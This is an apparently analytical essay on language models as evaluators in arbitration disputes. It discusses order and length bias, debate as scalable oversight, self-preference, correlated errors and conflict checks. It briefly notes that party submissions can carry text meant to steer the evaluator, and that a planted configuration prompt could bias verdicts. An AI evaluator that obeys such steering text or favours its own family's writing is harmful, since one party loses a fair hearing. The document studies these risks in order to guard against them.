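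### Order, length and tone

Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Of the 20 judge set-ups, three significantly favored whichever party came first, and five significantly favored whichever came second.

Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its higher reasoning budget, gave its most common answer 92% of the time when it saw no arguments. At that rate, two runs can give different answers up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11% of answers that changed when the order was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so two runs would differ at most 6% of the time. The 18% of its answers that changed are much harder to explain as chance.

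Models simulating jurors may also be influenced by what they read first. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), they tended to keep their first impressions of a criminal case after reading the defendant's statement. In the uptime dispute, an evaluator that first reads a one-sided account of the outage might give too little weight to a later technical explanation.

Having a model read the briefs in both orders doesn't correct a preference for length or polish. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models on pairs designed so that the worse answer looked better. Even when results were averaged over both orders, the models agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. On an easier set, the median model scored 89%. Few real pairs of briefs are this misleading, but a party could exploit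 the preference, for example by hiding a weak explanation of the outage in twenty polished pages.

The models seemed to have better information than they used in their verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while reading, and it matched the human labels 84.6% of the time. After they removed the influence of length and other surface features, it still scored 68.6%. To try this, an arbitration institution would need access to a model's activations and a set of human-labelled disputes to train the classifier.

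There is less evidence on how a confident tone affects models. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* warns that models can place too much trust in text with a formal or institutional style. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* found that emotional statements could help or harm a defendant. Neither result shows whether a model would respond differently if a supplier wrote "the system was certainly available" instead of "our log shows no outage". A test of this would keep the facts and arguments the same and change only how certain the writer sounded. A submission can also contain text meant to steer the evaluator rather than to persuade it.

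### Debate before a judge

Hearing two opposing advocates might still be the best protection against being misled by either. AI safety researchers have studied debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In these debates, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested AI debate on ten scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a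 change that could easily be due to chance.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and the judges' true accuracy could be close to chance. Because they started below 50%, confusing them would also have raised their accuracy somewhat, by moving it toward 50%. More confident judges were right more often, however. In a larger group that also included judges who later discussed the debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

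Debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models changed by about three points or less. These models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. But debate also failed to help Claude Sonnet 4 when its instructions gave it a false belief at the start. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

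*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairings where debate failed, adding a critic made the judge do much less checking of its own. An evaluator in a dispute might likewise read two confident briefs without opening the logs.

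Debate may work better in arbitration than in a science quiz, because the parties know things that the evaluator doesn't. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many of the errors people made with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to point that evidence out. For example, a supplier will want the evaluator to know if the buyer's log counts a broken connection at the buyer's own office as downtime.

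### Procedural answers

An institution could reduce the advantage of a better advocate by giving both parties the same drafting model and usage allowance. In the persuadability study, the effect was usually smallest when Claude faced Gemini, an advocate of similar strength. Using the same tools would not remove the differences between the parties' lawyers, but it would help the two-person supplier. The drafting model should probably come from a different family than the evaluator, in case the evaluator rates text from its own family more highly.

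Both briefs should have the same length limit, and the evaluator should read them in both orders. If the winner changes with the order, a person should decide the case.

Each side should see everything the other files and have a chance to reply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference, but its judges could check the answers to code and logic problems themselves. In the uptime dispute, by contrast, the supplier may be the only one who can explain the 26-minute gap in its log. If comments are invited on a draft verdict, both parties should give them, and a new run should consider them together, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily abandoned its own earlier answers.

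Finally, for each finding of fact, the verdict should cite the exhibit that supports it, down to the log line, and the strongest exhibit against it. Ordinary software can confirm that the cited lines exist, and a person can read them to see whether they support the finding. The verdict should include the opposing exhibit because the models in Xu's study could often quote the opposing evidence but still left it out of their verdicts. For the disputed 26 minutes, the evaluator would have to cite both the buyer's record of the outage and the gap in the supplier's log, so the supplier could see which finding to challenge.

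## Self-preference when a model judges text that a model wrote

The supplier in the uptime dispute might draft its brief with the same language model that will judge the case, by chance or on purpose. Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to rate text by itself or its model family above the text's real quality. A high rating alone doesn't show self-preference. If a strong model writes a clear brief and a weak one writes a muddled brief, a fair evaluator should prefer the clear one, even if the evaluator wrote it.

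### Separating bias from quality

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models answer the same questions. They counted how often each model picked its own answer as better, and how often a panel of three other models picked that answer. The DBG score ("difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the first percentage minus the second. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the panel picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, meaning it slightly underrated its own answers relative to the panel. Comparing Qwen's choices only with Llama's would suggest the opposite, because Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

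In mathematical terms, the score is an average over all the questions:

DBG = average of [ σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*) ]

Here *δ* is the quality of the evaluator's own text minus the quality of the rival text, and *b* is the evaluator's bias towards its own text. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the evaluator's model drafted the supplier's brief, another model drafted the buyer's, and the buyer's is slightly better, with *δ* = −0.3. An unbiased evaluator would pick the supplier's brief σ(−0.3) = 43% of the time. A bias of 0.5 would raise this to σ(0.2) = 55%, an increase of 12 percentage points that makes the weaker brief more likely to be picked. If the supplier's brief were far better, with *δ* = 3, the same bias would only raise the probability from 95% to 97%. Self-preference therefore matters most when the briefs are close in quality, and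 a test that compares a strong model's text with text from weak models will understate it.

The panel's judgments are only a proxy for quality. They agreed with human graders on 74 of 100 pairs, and if all three models tend to rate long answers higher, length counts as quality in the DBG score.

A weak judge can also get a high DBG score without favouring its own answers. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers half the time, so if those answers deserve to win 5% of the time, its DBG score is 45 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against a model 140 times its size, while the 14B version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but those models may mostly be better at judging. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost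 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a measure of self-preference can mislead if it ignores the quality of the answers. The researchers tested four families of open models on pairs of chatbot answers. Judges never saw their own answers, but they did see answers from a larger or smaller model in the same family. When the researchers compared how each judge treated its own family with how it treated the others, Qwen seemed strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4). But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

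### How large the bias is

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range of self-preference. Ten models judged answers to Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, and the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Glm-4-flash rated itself 90% above the average rating it got from the other judges, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% below. These results show that the bias can go in either direction, but the percentages are hard to interpret because Elo ratings have no natural zero and the comparison is with other models rather than people.

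Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found the same split among 20 models. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear bias. The researchers tried to control for quality by using only pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs. When both answers came from other models, it chose the one the researchers had designated beforehand in 43.4% of pairs, so its bias was about 31 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of about 23 points against itself.

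A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the three that scored near zero, but it seems to have chosen almost entirely by position, since it chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time and the designated answer equally rarely. The pairs also may not have been equal, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the margin allowed.

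The most recent figures are less mixed. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows four of the eight models.

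| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answers higher than other judges did | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them best overall. Their average ranking for it was about second, so its bias score could hardly have exceeded 0.97. Qwen3.8-27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges did. In a separate test on simulated patient consultations, the average bias was about half as large.

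These figures measure disagreement with other models, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right about some of its own. A model may also favour its own work without recognising it, which would disadvantage the opposing party about as much as if it did. For example, a model that favours answers listing the exceptions first will write that way and give higher scores to other answers that do the same.

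Chae and colleagues found no self-preference when they removed writing style. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 story ingredients, such as characters and settings, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than those of other models, but the best selections also got high scores from nearly every judge. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18.

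That result is good evidence that a raw gap between scores can be misleading. It is weaker evidence about briefs, because they have a style, which the lists of story ingredients lack.

### What might cause it

One proposed cause of self-preference is that models recognise their own style. Chae and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. This correlation does not establish that recognition causes the preference, because a more capable model could be better at recognising its own text and also write better text.

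Chae and colleagues tested whether beliefs about authorship matter. They took selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each selection appeared under both labels, so half the labels were false. Judges gave the same work 0.43 points more when it was labelled as their own, and the real author made no difference. Relative to unlabelled work, six of the ten judges both raised scores for "their own" work and lowered them for others'. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for others'. With research proposals, which are closer to legal briefs, the label added about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, though it slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

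So models respond to authorship when they are told about it, but that doesn't show that they recognize authorship without being told. In the medical study, however, adding real model names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Perhaps the words "your own" affect a model more than a product name that it may not connect with itself.

Another possible cause is familiarity. A language model may prefer text whose tokens it finds predictable. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a judge from the same family as the writer gave each token about twice the probability that a judge from another family did. When the researchers controlled for this difference, the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity caused that 61%, because a shared idea of good writing could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

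Chae and colleagues doubt the familiarity explanation because each model had recognisable habits in choosing story ingredients but didn't favour its own choices. However, every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so the wording was equally familiar whoever chose them, and familiarity with prose could still contribute to self-preference.

The third explanation is shared training data. Developers often train one model on another's output, and the trained model may then write in a way the other rates highly. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage in a paper of that name. An evaluator could therefore favor a brief even from another company's model, if that model was trained on the evaluator's output. Outsiders usually can't check whether it was, since few developers publish their full training data.

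Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations. The models' DBG scores, which measure self-preference, were then only 2.1 and 1.1 points. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two different sets of comparison scores (10.5 and 2.1 in one place, 6.1 and 7.6 in another). The scores may also be low because the shared training made the two models write more alike. In a dispute, a low score between such models would therefore give little assurance that either would judge a brief written by a human lawyer fairly against one written by a model.

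### Three situations in a dispute

Suppose a model from the evaluator's family drafted the supplier's brief and a model from another family drafted the buyer's. Awuni and colleagues ran the closest test of this situation, because their judges rated text by other models in their family rather than their own text. Judges gave their own family's answers an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points, depending on the family, and 6.7 on average. This probably understates the effect for a judge whose choices don't depend on the order of the answers, because the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of comparisons when the order changed, and the researchers counted those as ties. In the comparisons where the choice stayed the same, the advantage was 21.1 points, though these comparisons may not be typical.

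The figures come from older open models judging chatbot answers, so applying them to briefs is an inference. I expect self-preference to have a smaller effect when a model judges whether 217 minutes is more than 216, and perhaps a larger one when it judges whether a party used "reasonable efforts", where taste matters more.

An AI judge might also have to compare a brief written by a person with one written by a model. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which models judging clinical answers could prefer AI-written answers to human-written ones, apparently because of their length and language. A buyer whose lawyer writes without AI might therefore be at a disadvantage, whichever model drafted the supplier's brief.

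If models from the evaluator's family drafted both briefs, the bias should mostly cancel out. In the earlier example, each brief gets a bonus of 0.5, and the supplier's chance returns to 43%. This result comes from the formula rather than an experiment on briefs, and Awuni and colleagues only compared answers from different families. The cancellation would also be incomplete if the buyer's lawyer rewrote half of the buyer's draft and the supplier submitted its own unedited. The bias cancels only when the evaluator compares the briefs. If it scores each one separately against a pass mark, both scores may be too high.

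The most troubling situation is when the evaluator's developer is a party to the dispute, for example when a customer withholds fees after an outage of the developer's service. The experiments described here test whether a model favours certain text, not whether it favours its developer. The nearest evidence is an earlier experiment, described by Chae and colleagues, in which three commercial models judged blog posts labelled with different names. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so the scores seemed to depend more on a name's reputation than on whether it was the judging model's own.

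That evidence is too indirect to predict what would happen when money depended on the verdict. But the parties don't need a prediction to reject the arrangement, because the evaluator would fail the legal test of independence described earlier, and its developer could change the model before the hearing without the customer knowing.

### What the remedies achieve

Researchers have measured the effects of several remedies, all in tests on chatbot or medical answers. The last two rows come from Zhang and colleagues and from *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), which corrects a judge's confidence using comparisons that people have already decided.

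| Remedy | Measured effect on the bias |
|---|---|
| Hide model names | Slightly larger: 1.24 places instead of 1.15 |
| Rewrite both texts in one style | Llama-3.1-8B: from 18.7 points to 7.2; Qwen2.5-72B: from 2.0 to 1.2 |
| Use a judge from another family | Avoids an average same-family advantage of 6.7 points |
| Pick a winner on each criterion, then count | 31.5% smaller on average |
| Pull judges towards their consensus | From between −21% and +56% to between −15% and +4% |
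| Correct using human verdicts | Median reduction of about 46% |

Hiding names is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and prevents a well-known name from influencing the result, although it leaves the style unchanged. The label experiment also suggests that an institution asking an evaluator to check a draft award should not tell the evaluator that it wrote the draft.

Rewriting both briefs addresses style directly, but Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to be "attractive" or "humorous", and those styles are of little use in arbitration. They used a text-comparison model to check that the meaning stayed roughly the same. That check is too weak for a legal brief, where changing "about 190 minutes" to "190 minutes" could lose a case, so each party would have to approve the rewritten version of its own brief. The rewriting model should also come from a different family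 than either drafting model, because otherwise it may leave one brief almost unchanged.

Using an evaluator from another family seems the better first step, because it doesn't require changing the briefs. But it can be hard to find out who wrote them, since a party may have used three models and a lawyer and may not want to say so. An institution that doesn't supply both parties with the same tool could require them to disclose what they used. A panel of models from several families is another option, but its composition matters. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the writers chose a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of that difference is favouritism, since dropping one family from the balanced panel changed up to 13.4% of results.

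The way an institution asks for a verdict also affects the bias. In the medical study, giving judges a rubric made almost no difference to the bias, which was 1.26 places without one and 1.22 with it. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias more, though by less than a third, when they made judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then counted the wins. In a dispute, the equivalent would be to ask which brief is right about the slow pages, then about the planned maintenance, and so on, which fits well with asking about each duty separately.

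Statistical correction has the most impressive results but suits arbitration least. Zhang and colleagues train a small network to pull each model judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. On their own test set, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They admit the method can make a good judge worse and may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

The method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* avoids that problem by learning from human verdicts. It searches for groups of comparisons in which the judge is overconfident or underconfident, such as those involving its own model family, and adjusts its confidence there. Accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. But the method needs many comparisons that humans have already decided. The remaining family error was more than four times as large on a dataset of 709 comparisons as on one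 of 53,800, although the datasets differed in other ways. Few arbitration institutions have even 709 comparable disputes, and fewer know which model drafted each brief.

An institution could measure the bias on real contract disputes with a much smaller sample. It would take a set of closed cases and have models from two families each draft a brief for both parties, using the same evidence. An evaluator from each family would then judge every case twice, with the two families swapping sides the second time. If both evaluators find for the supplier more often when their own family wrote the supplier's brief, the cause is unlikely to be that one family writes better briefs.

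## Correlated errors and the independence of evaluators

An institution worried about one model's biases can use several models and take a majority vote. This helps more when the models make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting comes from a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. The question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct answer, *p* is above one half, and the voters are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, a larger (odd) panel is more likely to reach the right answer, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

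For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is:

P = sum, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Suppose nine evaluators decide whether slow pages count as downtime, the contract has a right answer, and each evaluator has a 68% chance of finding it. Adding the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine are right gives:

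126 × 0.68⁵ × 0.32⁴ + 84 × 0.68⁶ × 0.32³ + 36 × 0.68⁷ × 0.32² + 9 × 0.68⁸ × 0.32 + 0.68⁹ = 0.192 + 0.272 + 0.248 + 0.132 + 0.031 = 0.875

Nine mediocre evaluators would therefore make a fairly good panel, and 101 of them would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

The independence assumption is the weak point. Evaluators can be dependent even if they never see one another's answers, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes can share a cause without influencing each other. If someone deleted 100 minutes of downtime from the supplier's log, all nine evaluators would read the same false record. If this lowered each one's chance of being right to 40%, the majority would be right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single evaluator, and adding more evaluators would lower that figure further.

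### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes measures how much information a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. Count an evaluator's error on a file as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and call the variance of that number *v*. If *n* evaluators are independent, the variance of their average error is *v*/*n*. If every pair of evaluators has an error correlation of *ρ*, the variance is larger:

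variance of the average = (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The effective number of votes is the number of independent evaluators that would produce the same variance:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine evaluators are equivalent to nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and to one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated. If the correlation *ρ* is 0.391, they are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent votes.

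The value 0.391 comes from an experiment. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same formula and takes *ρ* as the average correlation across all 36 pairs of judges. A second method, which does not assume that every pair is equally correlated, gave 2.16 effective votes for the nine judges. At a correlation of 0.391, three evaluators are worth 1.7 votes, five are worth 2.0, and no number of evaluators could be worth more than 1/0.391 = 2.6.

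Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, nor does it mean that two judges could replace nine. Two effective votes from excellent evaluators can be better than four from poor ones.

### Nine judges on 1,000 questions

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The main test used 1,000 questions, each already answered by 100 people, and Kohli used the most common human answer as the reference verdict.

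The judges were right about 68% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions. A simulation in which the judges kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently predicted a majority accuracy of about 94%. This is higher than the 87.5% from Condorcet's formula because the task has three possible answers, and independent judges who are wrong will often split between the two wrong ones, making it easier for the right one to win.

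The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two further sets of questions, the panel scored lower than the best single judge (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). But an institution could use the best judge instead only if it already had enough reference verdicts to identify it.

All nine judges, which came from seven model families, gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions. Those answers were right 90.9% of the time and wrong on 29 questions. If the judges had been equally accurate but made independent errors, their unanimous answers would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Agreement still had some value, because the panel was right on only 63.1% of the questions on which the judges disagreed.

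Hard questions could explain some of this, since everyone tends to fail on them. To check, Kohli sorted the questions into three groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed, and gave each simulated judge a separate error pattern for each group. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% with ten groups. Another test shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty 10,000 times. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.06, and no shuffle came near the observed 0.391.

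These tests measure how difficult a question is for people. A question that people find easy but that confuses every model would count as easy, and the models' errors on it would count as unexplained correlation. Whether difficulty explains the correlation doesn't matter to a party that loses because all nine models were confused.

The questions also involved no law, parties, briefs or contracts, although deciding whether one sentence follows from another resembles a small part of an evaluator's work, such as deciding whether a log entry supports an allegation. Many questions were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority answers. In a further test, the panel chose the better of two chatbot answers. The reference answers were clearer in this test, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, but it still had only 2.0 effective votes.

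### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the two models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models run by the AI company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

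When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. Sharing a company was associated with an increase in this agreement of 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard but only 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

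Most of those models are now old, but the pattern seems to have continued. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The three models chose the reference answer about 92% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 98% by majority vote, but these three reached 93.3%. Because they made fewer errors than weaker models, their shared errors would matter less often. But when one of them was wrong, a second opinion from another was unlikely to reveal it.

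Shared mistakes also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. Suppose this judge is right on 85 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60, with both right on 57 and both wrong on 12. If they choose the same wrong answer on 7 of those 12, the judge marks 57 + 7 = 64 of the weaker model's answers as correct, four more than it got right. A model more accurate than the judge gets too low a score, because the judge marks its correct answers as wrong on questions the judge itself got wrong. In the study, judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

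This can happen without any preference for a familiar style, though it can look like self-preference. In the uptime dispute, a small model might draft an award that overlooks the exclusion for planned maintenance. A larger model that makes the same mistake would approve the draft, even if it rated the style poorly.

Choosing different models at different institutions might not protect the parties either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, while independent random rankings would have excluded about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so excluding them wasn't necessarily an error. But a supplier that uses the same uptime clause in 200 contracts could similarly lose disputes over slow pages at every institution.

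### How a unanimous panel can hide a legal disagreement

So far, an error has meant a verdict that differs from a reference verdict. Models can also agree on a question that divides qualified lawyers. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found an example in the Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers, using the same questions, official marking rules and model answers.

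Three of the essays answered a company law question correctly but did not cite the provision that the model answer treated as decisive, an exception protecting people who deal with a company in good faith. The marking rules give 0 to 1 out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but do not specify how serious it is to omit a decisive citation. One examiner considered the omission fatal and gave the essays 1, 1 and 2. The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

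None of the 26 models consistently adopted the stricter examiner's reading. Twenty-two gave average marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between the lenient and strict marks. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict reading, with marks of 1 and 0.5 on two of the essays, but it gave the third essay 5.5. Larger and more expensive models were no more likely to adopt the strict reading.

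The usual measures of agreement make the models look better than the examiners. On all 15 essays, three leading models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. Nearly all of the models' apparent advantage came from those three essays, where the examiners split over a question the rules had left open and the models did not.

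Only one of the study's three examiners read the rules strictly. If a third of all qualified examiners would do so, and each model drew its reading at random in the same proportions, the chance that none of the 26 models would read the rules strictly is about 1 in 38,000. If only one examiner in twenty would do so, the chance is about 26%. A sample of three is too small to establish which proportion is closer to the truth. The study does show that a qualified examiner can hold a reading that none of 26 models adopts.

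One plausible explanation is that each model gives only the answer it rates most likely. Suppose an evaluator correctly estimates that 60% of arbitrators would call a page that takes forty seconds to load "down", as six of the ten arbitrators imagined earlier did. If it has to give one verdict, it will answer "down" every time, and so will eight other evaluators with the same estimate. The supplier then loses nine to none on a question that divided the arbitrators almost evenly. A human tribunal would quite often have included a dissenter, whose reasons the supplier could have read.

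As in that earlier example, choosing evaluators by how well they match the majority of a panel filters out the minority reading. High agreement among the remaining evaluators won't reveal what is missing. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, warns that agreement checks cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. The study found a possible example outside law. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated more strongly with AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18), though the evidence for a difference was weak.

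Besides asking each evaluator for a verdict, an institution can ask it to estimate how many arbitrators in ten would accept each reading and to give the best argument for the reading it rejects. The estimates may be poor, so the institution should check them against cases that several arbitrators have decided. But if nine evaluators all estimated that six in ten arbitrators would accept a reading, the parties would at least learn that the question is close.

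### Independence from the parties

An evaluator also has to be independent in the legal sense, and a low error correlation is no evidence of that. An evaluator that the supplier owns might make quite different mistakes from the rest of a panel because it favours the supplier. Adding it could raise the panel's effective number of votes while making the panel less fair.

Arbitrators generally have to disclose anything that could raise justifiable doubts about their independence, such as shares in a party or regular work for its lawyers. A model can't search its own history for such ties, so the institution that offers it and the vendor that supplies it have to investigate instead. They need to establish who trained, owns, pays for and configured the model.

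| Question | What a conflict check would cover | What the parties should be told |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained it? | Whether a party, its lawyers or its trade association supplied legal training data or reference verdicts | The known sources, and what the vendor refuses to reveal |
| Who owns it? | Investments and parent companies that connect the vendor with a party or an interested outsider | Every such connection and roughly how large it is |
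| Who pays for it? | What the vendor and the institution earn from each party and its lawyers | Who pays in this case, and whether either side is a regular customer |
| Who configured it? | Who wrote the prompts, chose the model version and set the rule for ties | The prompts, version and settings, and any later changes |

Training can tie an evaluator to a party even if no party worked on the model, for example if a trade association picked the experts who supplied the reference verdicts. An institution that trains an evaluator on its own past awards, as the American Arbitration Association has done, should also tell the parties which kinds of dispute those awards came from. An evaluator trained mostly on construction cases may reflect that industry's ideas about delay.

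The ownership check has to extend beyond the two parties. Suppose the supplier blames the outage on its hosting company, which has invested in the evaluator's developer. The hosting company is not a party, but a finding that its data centre failed could cost it money. Searching the developer's list of shareholders for only the buyer and the supplier would miss this connection.

Payment matters most when one side is a repeat customer. A supplier with 300 disputes a year is worth more to an institution than a buyer with one, and the institution may not want to lose it. Human arbitrators can also be tempted to favor repeat customers, but an institution that controls a model's settings could shift the outcome of all 300 disputes with one change. To guard against this, the institution could finalize each new version before the disputes it will apply to begin, and have someone outside the institution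 test how the change affects win rates for regular customers.

Configuration is the easiest influence to overlook, because a neutral company may have built the model. The supplier's standard contract might name a well-known evaluator but attach a prompt with the instruction to "treat brief interruptions as normal operation". The buyer should see that prompt before signing and be able to run the evaluator on sample disputes, since the effect of such an instruction is hard to predict from reading it.

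Vendors are unlikely to fully disclose their training data, so the parties might accept a vendor's signed statement that neither party supplied legal data, and the results of tests on invented disputes in which the parties swap names and roles. If the evaluator finds for a company more often when its real name appears, the institution should not use it in that company's cases. If the tests show no such bias, that would be only moderately reassuring, because the evaluator might favour suppliers in general rather than one named supplier.

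Models are badly suited to a panel based on the three-person tribunals common in arbitration, where each party would pick one evaluator and the institution would pick a third. Each party could privately run the file through every available model and nominate one that decides in its favour, which it can't do with human arbitrators. It would be safer for the institution to draw models at random from a fixed list, after removing any with a tie to the case.

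### Whether a mixed panel helps

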